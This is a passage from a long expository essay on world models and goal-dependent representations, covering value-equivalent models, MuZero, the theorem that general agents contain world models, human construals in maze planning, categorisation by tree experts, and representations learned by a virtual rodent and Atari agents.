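$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}_{A \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s),\; S' \sim p(\cdot \mid s,A)}\big[\, r(s,A) + \gamma v(S') \,\big].$$

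A model $\tilde m$ has its own rewards and transition probabilities, and therefore its own operator $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$. It is *value equivalent* to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and all } v \in \mathcal{V}.$$

With $v_1$ alone, any model of the lever that gives the hall probability $c$ and splits the rest evenly between cellar and attic is acceptable, because it yields 4.5. Under $v_2$, the lever is worth $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ in the real house but $0.9 \times (2 + 6c)$ in such a model. These values agree only if $c = 0$, so only the true probabilities are acceptable under both functions.

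The same thing happens in larger environments. Each new function adds a linear equation that the probabilities must satisfy, unless it is a combination of functions already in the set. A policy that never takes an action provides no information about that action, so the set of policies has to cover all of them. For known rewards and a finite set of states $S$ and actions $A$, Grimm and colleagues proved that $m$ policies and $k$ functions, none of them redundant, leave a set of models with at most

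$$|S|\,\big(|S||A| - mk\big)$$

dimensions. With 20 states and 5 actions, five suitable policies cover every action, and each additional function then lowers this limit by 100. At twenty functions it reaches zero, and only the true model remains.

A wrong model can be the better choice when the model has to be simple. Suppose the agent's model can predict only one next room. If it is trained to predict the right room, it will predict the cellar or the attic, so it will be right half the time but value the lever at 0 or 9. Training it to get the value right will instead make it predict the hall, which is never the right room but gives the correct value of 4.5. MuZero's $g$ is similarly limited to one next hidden state for each action.

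Grimm and colleagues tested this in a four-room grid, a game of catching falling objects, and Cartpole. They trained some models to maximize the probability of the observed transitions and others for value equivalence. They limited the complexity of all the models and trained them on data from random actions. Planning with the value-equivalent models generally gave better policies, especially under the tightest limits.

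### More policies or more goals

The functions in $\mathcal{V}$ can be arbitrary. One of them might be 1 when a lamp blinking beside a maze is on and 0 when it is off, even if no policy ever earns anything from the lamp. A model has to predict the lamp to get that function right. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, therefore dropped the free choice of functions and required only that each policy have the same value function in the model as in the environment:

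$$\mathcal{M}^\infty(\Pi) = \{\tilde m : \tilde v_\pi = v_\pi \text{ for all } \pi \in \Pi\}.$$

Many models can satisfy this even when $\Pi$ contains every possible policy, and a policy that is optimal in any of them is also optimal in the real environment. Grimm and colleagues proved that such a model can be arbitrarily wrong about any part of the state that affects no policy's value; for example, the lamp could stay on for ever in the model.

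The model can also be wrong about how the agent moves. One model trained on a version of the four-room grid included many diagonal steps, which are impossible in the real grid. These errors balanced out, so every policy still had the right value.

More policies will therefore not force an agent to learn a complete model if the reward stays the same, but more goals can. If a second task rewards the agent for crossing the maze while the lamp is on, the lamp affects value and the model has to predict it. What the goals depend on matters more than how many there are, so a courier with a thousand addresses still doesn't need to predict the lamp if no delivery depends on it.

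MuZero's training guarantees much less than proper value equivalence for all policies. Under a smoothness assumption, Grimm and colleagues showed that reducing a simplified version of MuZero's loss also reduces the error in proper value equivalence, but only for the policy MuZero is currently playing. They then modified MuZero so that it also learned from the value functions of its own past policies. This raised its median score over the 57 Atari games by a small but significant amount.

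### How good is the learned model?

A model trained mainly on one policy may be accurate for that policy but poor for others. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 30 MuZero agents in Cartpole, 30 in Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and 20 in Breakout. It compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the real game gave.

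For an agent's own way of playing, the model's predictions were almost exact one or two steps ahead. The error grew with every further step, even within the ten steps (five in Breakout) that the model ran for in training. A further test covered every possible sequence of eight actions in Cartpole and four in the other two games. The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

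They also used models saved at one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other points. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own point in training. In Cartpole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later policies. This limits planning, because a search in the model can find a better policy only if the model predicts a higher return for it. The pattern was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because different policies earn similar rewards over only five steps.

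To test how this affected planning, He and colleagues replaced MuZero's learned value estimates at the end of each simulated sequence with random play inside the model, so that the value network could not compensate for the model's errors. When they also removed the policy network's suggestions, planning worked somewhat in Cartpole, though much worse than with the true rules, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the suggestions, planning did somewhat better than the policy network alone in Cartpole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. In Cartpole, they found that the suggestions kept the search close to familiar actions, where the model was more accurate. They speculate that the model may help MuZero mainly by helping it represent values and policies better, and less by letting it discover new ones.

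MuZero's learned model supports long searches better in Go than in Atari. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero in Go with searches of about a tenth of a second per move, then let it search for up to ten seconds. It gained as much from the extra time as AlphaZero did with the true rules. In Atari, the benefit of more search levelled off at around 100 simulations. The Go result doesn't contradict the later experiments, because MuZero's policy network and value estimates guided its search.

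Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) later examined the hidden states themselves in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*. They trained MuZero on five games together with a decoder, a network that reconstructs the board or screen from the hidden state. In Go (on a small board) and Gomoku, the decoder reproduced the stones accurately for positions like those in recent training. Even when the model ran from the opening position without seeing the board again, the decoded positions followed the real game fairly well. In Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, the decoded screens stayed close to the real ones for about five steps, the length used in training, and then drifted away. Small moving objects blurred or vanished.

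These hidden states are not those of an ordinary MuZero, because the decoder's errors were part of the loss. Guei and colleagues gave those errors 25 times as much weight in the Atari games as in the board games, but reconstruction was still worse in the Atari games. Playing strength changed little. The Go and Gomoku programs gained 89 and 49 rating points over versions without a decoder, and the Atari results were mixed. The experiment shows that MuZero can encode the board in its hidden states without playing worse. A better test of whether it does so without being trained to would be to train a decoder on a frozen, unmodified MuZero and compare it with a decoder trained on a random network.

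The Breakout decoder failed to show the ball, yet the agent averaged 359 points, which would be very hard without tracking it. The ball covers only a few pixels, so the decoder can leave it out with little reconstruction error, but the agent loses the rally if it loses track of the ball. The ball's absence from the decoded image is therefore weak evidence that the agent has no concept of it.

Guei and colleagues think the board games came out better because they are visually simpler. It may also matter that almost any stone in Go can affect who wins, so a model trained to predict value has less to leave out.

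### Agents with many goals

MuZero's model could be wrong about unfamiliar play partly because each copy learned one game with one reward. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals must have a reasonably accurate model of its environment, even if nobody trained it to predict anything.

The environment in their theorem has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its probabilities don't change over time, the agent can get from any state to any other, and it always sees the true state. The agent uses its history and a given goal to choose actions, without randomness. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "pull the lever, arrive in the attic, return to the hall", or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

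Two numbers describe how capable the agent is. For every goal of depth up to $n$, its probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable probability. The failure rate $\delta$ thus measures regret, how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. Under these conditions, the agent's choices determine an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P$ with

$$\big|\hat P - P\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

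For a transition with $P = 0.5$ and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.024 at depth 1,001. For an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best success rate ($\delta = 0.9$), the error is still at most about 0.071 at depth 1,001, so longer goals can compensate for a much lower success rate.

The bound is much weaker for rare events. If $P = 0.001$, the first agent's error at depth 101 could be almost five times the probability, so a capable agent may have learned nothing useful about such an event.

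The proof gives a procedure for recovering the probabilities. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often the agent expects the lever to lead to the attic. The researcher gives the agent the goal of pulling the lever ten times and reaching the attic either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. The two alternatives require different first actions, so the agent's first action reveals which one it chose.

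For the real lever, the chance of reaching the attic at most four times in ten is 0.377, so a perfect agent chooses "more than four". The chance of at most five is 0.623, so it chooses "at most five". The switch comes at $r = 5$, and dividing by the ten pulls gives an estimate of 0.5. An imperfect agent may switch somewhat too early or too late, which is why $\delta$ appears in the bound. More pulls give a finer estimate but require deeper goals.

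An agent would fail this test if it planned with the false model in which the lever always leads to the hall. That model was good enough for one value function, but not for these goals. The agent would predict no chance of reaching the attic, so it would choose "at most $r$" even for $r = 0$, where its real chance of success is less than one in a thousand.

The result doesn't hold for short-sighted agents, whose every goal must come true immediately after the first action. To reach the attic in one step, an optimal agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can recover even a rough estimate of the probabilities from such an agent's policy.

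They also tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed some goals completely, so the theorem gave no guarantee about the recovered model's accuracy. The model's average error still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed two of the assumptions. If the agent may choose at random, the result requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two alternatives would always achieve at least half the best success rate, and we could learn nothing from its choices. Below one half, the agent must favour the better alternative whenever the difference is large enough, and the error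 again shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The theorem also holds when the agent sees only part of the state, even if all states look the same to it. This is less impressive than it sounds because the goals still refer to the true states and there is no time limit. After its first move, the agent can wander at random until it has pulled the lever often enough, and it may achieve the goal without being able to tell. Only the first move reflects what it knows about the lever. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false, and that an agent whose goals refer only to what it observes may not need to know the hidden world at all.

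Cifuentes showed that the agent can be less general than the original theorem requires. A goal such as "reach the attic exactly five times in ten" contains 252 alternatives, one for each order in which this can happen, but goals with only two alternatives are enough, such as three attics in a row or five cellars in a row. For agents that don't randomise and have a failure rate below one half, the error then shrinks as $\log n / n$, faster than in the original theorem.

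### Recoverable but not necessarily readable

The theorem recovers a model from the agent's behaviour, not from the activity of its network. Richens and colleagues stress that it proves the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. The researcher also chooses the states in advance. If the list includes "attic", the procedure returns a probability for the attic even if the agent has no concept of an attic that a person would recognise.

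An agent could store its answers to the lever goals in a table, with "more than $r$" for every $r$ up to four and "at most $r$" from five upwards. The probability 0.5 can be recovered from the table, although no entry contains it. A neural network could likewise spread such information over its weights and use only the part that the current goal requires. A probe on its activity for a single goal might then not detect the probability.

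Conversely, an agent may have an accurate model but plan so badly with it that it fails most of its goals. The theorem then guarantees nothing, but as Richens and colleagues point out, a probe could still find the model.

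## People planning routes and experts sorting trees

People also plan with simplified models, and what they leave out depends on their goal. This complicates any test of whether a network's concepts match human ones, because the same person may draw different distinctions for different purposes.

### Which obstacles enter the plan

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, studied how people simplify mazes. They call a simplified version of a problem a *construal*. In a maze, it is a set $c$ of obstacles that the person takes into account, planning as if the others weren't there. The value of representation, VOR, measures how good a construal is:

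$$\mathrm{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - C(c).$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the best plan for the simplified maze, $U(\pi_c)$ is how well that plan works in the real maze, and $C(c)$ is the number of obstacles in $c$. Each step towards the goal subtracts 1 from the total, and so does each obstacle the person considers.

Suppose the fixed walls of a maze leave two routes to the goal, one of six moves and one of ten. Obstacle A blocks the far end of the short route. Obstacle B stands beside the long route but doesn't block it. Someone who ignores A will plan to take the short route and get stuck. The model assumes they keep pushing against the obstacle forever. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Ho and colleagues used, this gives a total penalty of 100.

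| Obstacles considered | Result in the real maze | $U(\pi_c)$ | $C(c)$ | VOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | stuck on the short route | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| A | long route | −9.6 | 1 | −10.6 |
| B | stuck on the short route | −100 | 1 | −101 |
| A and B | long route | −9.6 | 2 | −11.6 |

The best construal contains only A. It is a false model of the maze but still leads to the best plan, much like the value-equivalent models that suit a planning program. Ho and colleagues allowed for some randomness by making the probability of a construal proportional to $e^{\mathrm{VOR}(c)/0.1}$, so people are about 22,000 times as likely to consider A alone as to consider both. The model therefore predicts that people will notice A, even though they never go near it, and ignore B, even though they walk past it.

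The real mazes had seven obstacles on an 11-by-11 grid. In the first experiment, 161 people solved twelve mazes and rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. Their awareness ratings were higher for the obstacles that the model included. A second experiment with 162 people had a similar result. In that one, the obstacles vanished after the first step, and people had to plan the whole route in advance.

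A third experiment, with 156 people, used four mazes with obstacles like A, which mattered for the plan but were far from the best path. After each maze, half of the participants saw two possible locations for an obstacle and had to pick the real one from memory. The odds of a correct answer nearly doubled with each standard deviation increase in the model's probability of including the obstacle. In two further experiments, with 167 and 179 people, each obstacle stayed hidden until the participant moved the mouse over it. People were more likely to uncover the obstacles that the model included, and looked at them for longer.

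People might remember some obstacles better just because they looked at or passed them. To test this, Ho and colleagues showed the same mazes to new participants who were only waiting for a red dot to appear. Others followed a trail of breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's path, so they made the same moves without planning. Adjusting for these groups' answers lowered the model's coefficient for memory accuracy only from 0.65 to 0.58, but it lowered the coefficient for reported awareness from 0.175 to 0.054. Much of what people say they noticed may therefore come from looking and moving, and the memory test is better evidence that planning itself affects what they take in.

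In the first experiment, an obstacle's distance from the path taken explained more of people's awareness of it than the model did. The model did much better than distance in the four special mazes, but Ho and colleagues had designed those mazes to separate the two explanations.

Ho and colleagues also leave open how people find a good construal. They offer their model as a standard for good simplification. To calculate the best construal, they solved each maze for all 128 subsets of its seven obstacles, which is far more work than solving it once with every obstacle included.

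Habit may be part of the answer. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) add a term to the model for learned habits and for objects that catch the eye. In their example, a driver used to North Dakota may watch for ice by default, while a driver from southern California may not. They tested their method for estimating such habits on simulated drivers, so their results aren't evidence about people. If habits work this way, though, what someone notices depends partly on their past goals.

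### When two walks count as the same

Ho and colleagues fix the squares of the maze in advance, and the goal affects only which obstacles the person considers. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) proposes that goals determine the states themselves.

Suppose there are six ways to walk from home to the park. If you only want to reach the park, all six count as the same. If you also want coffee, they split into the routes that pass your favourite café and those that don't. Amir and colleagues call such groups *telic states*, from the Greek word for end or purpose.

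In their formal version, an experience is a sequence of actions and observations, and a goal $g$ ranks probability distributions over experiences. Two distributions $P$ and $Q$ belong to the same telic state if the goal ranks each at least as high as the other:

$$P \sim_g Q \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P \succeq_g Q \ \text{ and } \ Q \succeq_g P.$$

In a given environment, each policy produces one such distribution, so the goal also sorts policies into groups. Learning means changing the policy until its distribution is close to those in a preferred group. Formal state abstraction, as in the labyrinth, instead starts with a list of states and a reward and determines which states can be merged.

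Amir and colleagues trace the idea to Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher from around the seventh century, who argued that we group things under a concept because they serve the same purpose. Different objects are cups, for example, because we can drink from them.

The theory is still largely untested. Amir and colleagues call their predictions about the brain speculative. They also predict that agents with telic states would learn some tasks faster, but they don't demonstrate it. The theory also relies on distinctions it doesn't explain. To sort routes by whether they pass a café, you must already be able to tell a café from a bakery. Goals might therefore determine how people group their experiences without explaining where the concepts within those experiences come from.

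### Things to save from a fire

People can combine familiar concepts into new categories when they need them. Barsalou (1983), in *Ad hoc categories*, gives the example of things to take from your home during a fire, which might include children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket. Ordinary categories such as "bird" follow clusters of properties, since animals with feathers usually also fly and build nests. The things to save from a fire share no such cluster, and the dog has far more properties in common with a fox than with the stereo.

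Barsalou gave 24 students sets of four items and asked what category each set belonged to. One set was moving to a remote part of Wyoming, sailing around the world, going to Mexico and becoming a drunk in Detroit. Half of the students first read a short story, which for this set was about a man whom the Mafia wanted to kill. Students who read no stories rated the ease of finding such categories at 4.3 out of 7, while those who read them rated it at 6.3. Agreement was also higher with the stories, at 0.90 compared with 0.59, on a scale where 1 means that everyone named the same category. Ordinary categories, such as fruit, scored about 6.9 for ease with or without a story.

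Once people have an ad hoc category in mind, it works much like an ordinary one. Some members are better examples than others, and in another experiment people agreed about which were better as closely as they did for ordinary categories. But the two kinds of category differed in a memory test, in which students studied twelve groups of four words and then recalled as many words as they could. They recalled at least one word from an average of 9.4 groups when the groups were ordinary categories, but from only 7.3 when the groups were ad hoc categories or random words. People seem to build ad hoc categories when they need them for a goal instead of keeping them ready in memory.

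### Three kinds of tree expert

Barsalou's students got their goals from a paragraph of text, but people who work with trees may have the same goals for decades. In *Categorization and Reasoning among Tree Experts*, Medin, Lynch, Coley and Atran (1997) asked taxonomists, landscapers and park maintenance workers to sort the same trees into groups. Taxonomists and maintenance workers both relied largely on physical form, though the two groups weighted features differently. Landscapers grouped trees by their uses in a landscape.

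Medin and colleagues also asked the experts to judge which other trees would share a property of a given tree. The taxonomists' and maintenance workers' answers followed the groups they had made, but the landscapers' answers didn't. The landscapers seem to have had at least two ways of grouping trees and to have used a different one for each task.

Coley, Medin and colleagues (1996), in *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought*, found a different division among the same three professions. They told participants about two new tree diseases, one affecting white pine and weeping willow and the other affecting two kinds of birch, and asked which would probably spread to more kinds of tree. Pine and willow are less alike than two kinds of birch, so a disease that affects both might affect trees in general. Across several such questions, taxonomists chose the disease affecting the more varied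 pair 86% of the time and landscapers 71%, but maintenance workers only 27%.

Almost all the maintenance workers chose the birches, often because birches get sick easily and are planted all over the city, which gives a disease more chances to spread. The workers' job includes removing diseased trees, and they took the question to be about how diseases spread, whereas many taxonomists took it to be about how well two trees represent all trees.

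Itzaj Maya in Guatemala, who know their local forest well, reasoned in a similar way about mammals. They chose the more varied pair 35% of the time, compared with 96% for students at the University of Michigan. One Itzaj woman thought that a disease of tapirs and squirrels would spread less than one of rats and mice, because tapirs and squirrels had probably caught it from something like a bat bite. The Itzaj did understand the value of a varied sample. When buying corn, they preferred to check cobs from two bags rather than two from the same bag.

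These comparisons don't isolate the effect of goals. Most of the taxonomists and landscapers had more formal education than the maintenance workers and may have been more used to abstract questions. Goals alone also don't easily explain why the landscapers, who sorted trees by use, often answered the disease questions as taxonomists did.

People differ even on which trees are good examples of a tree. In *Tall is typical*, Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000) asked 24 tree experts and 20 novices to rate 48 trees as examples of a tree. The two groups gave different ratings. Experts tended to give tall trees higher ratings, and neither group simply favoured the most average trees.

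### Agreement across jobs and cultures

People with very different lives can also agree on which categories are useful. Coley and colleagues asked Itzaj Maya and American students how far they would generalise a new property, for example from all trout to all fish. Both groups were about as willing to generalise to all oaks or all trout as to narrower groups, but much less willing to generalise to all trees or all fish. The students knew little about nature, so if experience shaped these judgements, the two groups should have differed.

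The result is more surprising because Rosch et al. (1976) had found that American students treat "tree" and "fish" as basic categories for living things. A basic category is the most general one whose members still have a lot in common. In that study, people listed an average of three shared features for furniture, nine for categories such as tables, and only about ten for narrower ones such as kitchen tables. Coley and colleagues suggest that the students knew most about trees in general but expected oaks to have more in common with each other than trees in general do.

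This agreement may reflect real divisions between species, but for the students, language could also explain it. The name "red oak" is built from the simpler name "oak", so even someone who can't recognise an oak could guess that oaks are an important group. The Itzaj may have reached the same category through experience.

Herders and botanists in Hungary also largely agree on how to classify pastures. *Classification of pasture habitats by Hungarian herders in a steppe landscape (Hungary)* reports that both groups sorted habitats by vegetation structure, salinity, water cover and soil fertility. They disagreed about one type of short-grass steppe, which herders put with the more fertile habitats and botanists with the salty ones. Its plants resemble those of degraded fertile steppe, but its deeper soil is salty, and botanists have long argued about where it belongs. Perhaps goals matter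 most in cases like this, where a habitat's properties fit more than one category. Both groups have reasons to care about soil and plants, so their agreement doesn't prove that the categories are independent of goals.

Anthropologists have argued for decades about why people classify nature. According to *Cognition, culture and utility*, Bronisław Malinowski held that people's knowledge of nature serves their survival, while Claude Lévi-Strauss held that people classify nature mainly to understand it. Brent Berlin later argued that people everywhere recognise natural breaks between kinds of plants and animals, and he distinguished general-purpose classifications, based on those breaks, from special-purpose ones. *Alternative ways of representing Zapotec and Cuicatec folk classification of birds* sets out the objection that this distinction is too rigid, because people combine the two types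 of classification according to circumstances.

### Concepts for naming and concepts for doing

A rough version of Berlin's distinction is still useful for comparing people with networks. A *naming concept*, such as "oak", "dog" or "obstacle", groups things by what they are, and people can apply it whatever their goal. A *doing concept* groups things by what they mean for a goal, such as "obstacle that forces me to take the long way round" or "thing to save from the fire". Solomon, Medin and Lynch (1999) point out in *Concepts Do More Than Categorize* that sorting things into categories is only one function of concepts.

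Having a word for a concept doesn't make it a naming concept. "Weed" is a common word, but what counts as a weed depends on what the gardener wants to grow. Barsalou suggests that people who often use an ad hoc category may come to remember it as well as they remember an ordinary one. A doing concept can also contain naming concepts, as "save the dog" contains "dog".

The distinction affects how researchers should compare a network with people. If a network's activity is similar for trees that suit a city street, whatever their species, it would match taxonomists' groups poorly but might match landscapers' groups well. The instructions people receive can also affect the comparison. In their study of mammals, Coley and colleagues asked people to put together the animals that "go together by nature", which encourages people to use naming concepts. A fair test for doing concepts would give the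 people and the network the same goal.

Researchers may also be more likely to overlook concepts learned for acting. Naming a sparse feature from the inputs that activate it is much like the task Barsalou's students had when they saw Wyoming, Mexico and Detroit without the story about the Mafia. If a feature groups situations that call for the same action, its inputs may look unrelated until the researcher knows the goal that action serves.

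## A virtual rodent: the same images under different training objectives

The tree experts differed in schooling as well as goals. With networks, researchers can keep the images and the design fixed and change the training objective. *Divergent representations of ethological visual inputs* (Lindsay, Merel and colleagues, 2021) came close to doing this with images from a virtual rodent.

### One design, eight objectives

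The rodent is a simulated animal that sees its surroundings from its own viewpoint. It has four tasks: crawling out of an uneven bowl, running and jumping over gaps, tapping an orb twice with a set pause between taps, and searching a maze for orbs. It gets no task label, so it has to work out which task it is in from what it sees. Its visual encoder is a ResNet, a common type of image network, which turns each 64-by-64-pixel frame into activity in 128 units. The agent combines this activity with proprioception, the sense of where its own limbs are. Networks with memory then estimate value and choose movements.

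Lindsay and colleagues took this encoder from a rodent that had learned all four tasks by reinforcement learning. They then trained new encoders of the same design on seven other objectives, using frames recorded while the rodent explored. Four objectives were supervised, meaning the network learned to predict labels that came with the frames. The other three were unsupervised and used only the images.

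The last column of the table shows how many principal components are needed to account for 85% of the variance in the final layer. If all 128 units always rose and fell together, one component would be enough.

| Training | What the network learned to do | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | predict the reward that followed | 1.3 |
| Supervised | name the task | 4.3 |
| Supervised | give the body's orientation | 3.7 |
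| Supervised | all three of these | 7 |
| Unsupervised | rebuild the image (autoencoder) | 10.7 |
| Unsupervised | rebuild the image from a noisy code (variational autoencoder) | 8 |
| Unsupervised | tell whether two frames were consecutive (contrastive predictive coding) | 5.3 |
| Reinforcement | earn reward in all four tasks | 22 |

Each of the first seven figures is an average over three networks, but there was only one reward-trained network. Besides their objectives, the networks also differed somewhat in their training images. The rodent learned from the frames its changing behaviour produced, while the other networks learned from a fixed collection.

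### Many dimensions, few active units

Lindsay and colleagues showed every network the same 2,048 test frames and used RSA to compare the networks at four layers. In the first of these layers, many pairs of networks had scores close to 1. In the last, many scores were close to 0, perhaps because the objective has more influence on later layers. On average, the reward-trained network was the least like the others, especially in the first three layers. Its closest matches were mostly the networks that had learned to name the task, which makes sense because the agent has to recognise its task by sight.

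Its activity was also sparse. For a unit with response $r_i$ to image $i$ out of $n$ images, Lindsay and colleagues measured sparsity as

$$s = \frac{1 - \frac{1}{n}\frac{(\sum_i r_i)^2}{\sum_i r_i^2}}{1 - \frac{1}{n}}.$$

A unit that responds equally to every image scores 0, one that responds to a single image scores 1, and one that responds equally to a quarter of the images scores about 0.75. Units in the last two layers of the reward-trained network tended to score higher than those in the other networks. The reward-trained network's activity patterns for most pairs of frames had a correlation near or below zero, even though the task-naming network represented many of these pairs as fairly similar.

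This result is nearly the opposite of what the small mazes suggest, where a learner that acts can merge many situations. A rodent with four tasks and 38 continuous movement controls may meet few situations that it can treat alike. Training with reward may also have removed fewer dimensions than the other objectives did, rather than adding any. Untrained networks also had high-dimensional activity in the last layer, and Lindsay and colleagues infer that supervised and unsupervised training reduced the number of dimensions.

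Low RSA scores can arise just from how networks pack their features into units. But networks with the same objective and different random starting weights had very similar representations, so chance differences in packing probably don't explain the low scores among the supervised and unsupervised networks. There was only one reward-trained network, so we can't make the same check for reinforcement learning.

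### Copying the rodent without looking

The high dimensionality might come from having to control 38 movements. To test this, Lindsay and colleagues trained networks to copy the rodent's actions. A network given only the current frame did very badly. Adding proprioception helped a lot, but the network then learned to set the activity of its visual encoder to zero. Blanking out the images made almost no difference to its accuracy, and a network with proprioception alone did about as well.

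The rodent does need vision to identify its task and do well. Lindsay and colleagues conclude that the encoder helps the rodent identify goals and plan over longer periods, through the networks with memory, and doesn't control each movement directly. Similarly, people walking to a taxi rank use their eyes to find it but place each foot largely by feel.

Even with proprioception, the copying networks explained only about 40% of the variance in the rodent's actions. They also had no memory, so they couldn't use something the rodent had seen a second earlier. The experiment shows that the current frame adds little to proprioception for predicting the rodent's next movement. It doesn't show that imitation in general makes no use of vision, and many robot models learn by imitation from camera images. Testing whether reward itself produced the 22 dimensions would require training a network with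 the same memory as the rodent to copy its actions.

From layer to layer in the encoder, the pairs of frames that produced similar activity shifted gradually from those with similar pixels towards those with similar movements. But a linear readout of the last layer predicted the movements poorly. The rodent's task may explain both results, since frames from the same task tend to go with similar kinds of movement even if they don't determine the next movement.

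### Labels, mice and untrained networks

Lindsay and colleagues also trained linear probes on the last layer of each network to predict the task, the reward and the orientation. Each supervised network did well on its own label. The variational autoencoder and the contrastive network did fairly well on all three. The reward-trained network did well on the task and relatively well on the other two, although it had not been trained to predict any of them.

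However, a probe could identify the task from many of the networks, including the untrained ones. The four environments look different enough that a probe can distinguish them using almost any transformation of the pixels. Untrained networks also had fairly high RSA scores with trained ones across the layers, so much of the similarity between networks comes from the images and the architecture.

Lindsay and colleagues last compared the networks with real mice, using public recordings from five areas of visual cortex made while the mice looked at photographs of natural scenes. Overall, the best matches were the reward-trained network, the contrastive network and the network that predicted reward. The second recorded layer of the reward-trained network was the best match for all five areas on average, though individual contrastive networks sometimes did better. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited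 resource system* reports that a contrastive objective gave the most accurate model of the mouse visual system. The two results are compatible, but with only one reward-trained network, we can't tell which objective is better.

A network's match with the brain need not come from learning. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, 2026) compared networks with brain scans of three people looking at 720 pictures of objects. Untrained networks matched early visual cortex at least as well as trained ones, and all four learning rules tested worsened the match with the first visual area.

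None of these tests compares the networks with human judgements. People can understand labels such as task, reward and orientation, but Lindsay and colleagues chose these labels because the simulator could supply them. A sparse unit in the reward-trained network might respond to something people have a word for, such as the edge of a gap, or to a mixture they have no word for.

### Later work with mice and players

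There seems to be no direct replication of the rodent study. *Mouse vs. AI* (Schneider, Canzano and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest later work, a competition in which mice and reward-trained agents do the same task in the same virtual landscape. Both have to reach an object within five seconds. The organisers then show each frozen agent the video that the mice saw and test how well its activity predicts that of the mice's recorded neurons. This removes one weakness of the rodent study, in which the agent had learned to forage and jump but the mice had only looked at photographs.

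The winning entries used different designs for acting well and for matching the brain. In *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* (Pham, Dao and colleagues, 2026), the agent that reached the target most reliably in fog and changed lighting had two convolutional layers and 1.4 million parameters. The network that best predicted neural activity had sixteen layers and 17.8 million parameters, and its predictions were best after about 200,000 training steps, well before training ended. The results show that design and training time can change the match to the brain while the objective stays the same. All the agents learned by reinforcement learning, so the results don't show how other objectives would have done.

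Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models*, used brain scans of 32 people playing Atari-style games. Activity in models that take images and text predicted the players' brain activity with an average correlation of 0.029, compared with 0.005 for a deep Q-network. The only information they took from the Q-network was how often it chose each action, so the comparison leaves open what its hidden layers represent and doesn't establish an advantage for describing over acting.

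In the same study, models with extra training in operating screens predicted brain activity about as well as ordinary vision-language models. In the ordinary models, asking for an action and asking for an analysis of the scene separately contributed similar amounts to the prediction (12.4% and 9.5%). In the action-trained models, asking for an action contributed 25.6%, and asking for an analysis added nothing. Training a model to act may therefore reorganise its representation without changing how well it predicts brain activity overall.

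### What Atari agents left out

In an earlier study, *Loss is its own Reward* (2016), Shelhamer, Mahmoudieh and colleagues looked for information that reward-trained networks lack. They trained agents on six Atari games, using a separate network for each game. They first showed that much of the learning lies in the representation. When they destroyed an agent's policy and value outputs but kept the rest of its network, it recovered its skill far faster than it had first acquired it.

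They then froze the features from which the agent chose its moves and trained decoders to do other tasks. The table compares each decoder's accuracy with that of a network trained from start to finish on the same task.

| What the decoder had to find | Pong | Qbert | Seaquest | Space Invaders | BeamRider | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the immediate reward was positive, negative or zero | 99% | 63% | 67% | 29% | 25% | 44% |
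| Which frame in a short sequence was out of place | 91% | 33% | 43% | 38% | 42% | 117% |
| Which actions came between frames | 56% | 62% | 58% | 69% | 62% | 81% |

Guessing finds the misplaced frame 25% of the time, so the 33% for Qbert is at most slightly better than chance. In Breakout, by contrast, the agent's features worked better than training from scratch. The low scores for immediate reward are not very surprising, because an agent that estimates all future reward doesn't need to isolate what it will earn on the next step.

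Shelhamer and colleagues think the features may be narrowly tuned to the task that the reward defines. But they compared them with networks trained for each decoding task, so we don't know whether training on reward removed the information or a random network would have lacked it too. The rodent's encoder seems to have kept more information, and it was trained on four tasks instead of one game. But the tests differ too much for us to attribute the difference to the number of tasks.

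Training agents on the reward, misplaced-frame and missing-action tasks together before reinforcement learning also improved their final score in four of the six games and barely changed it in the other two. Training a variational autoencoder to reconstruct the screen mostly hurt performance. Both kinds of training teach the network to describe the game, but the first focuses on what changes and what the player did.

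### Adding prediction to reward

Fang and Stachenfeld (2023), in *Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain*, studied the effect of a predictive objective in a setting small enough to draw. An agent on an eight-by-eight grid has to find a hidden reward. Its encoder turns a picture of the grid into a short vector $z_t$, from which one network estimates action values. In some agents, a second network $T$ also learns to predict how the vector will change, by reducing

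$$\lVert z_t + T(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1} \rVert^2.$$

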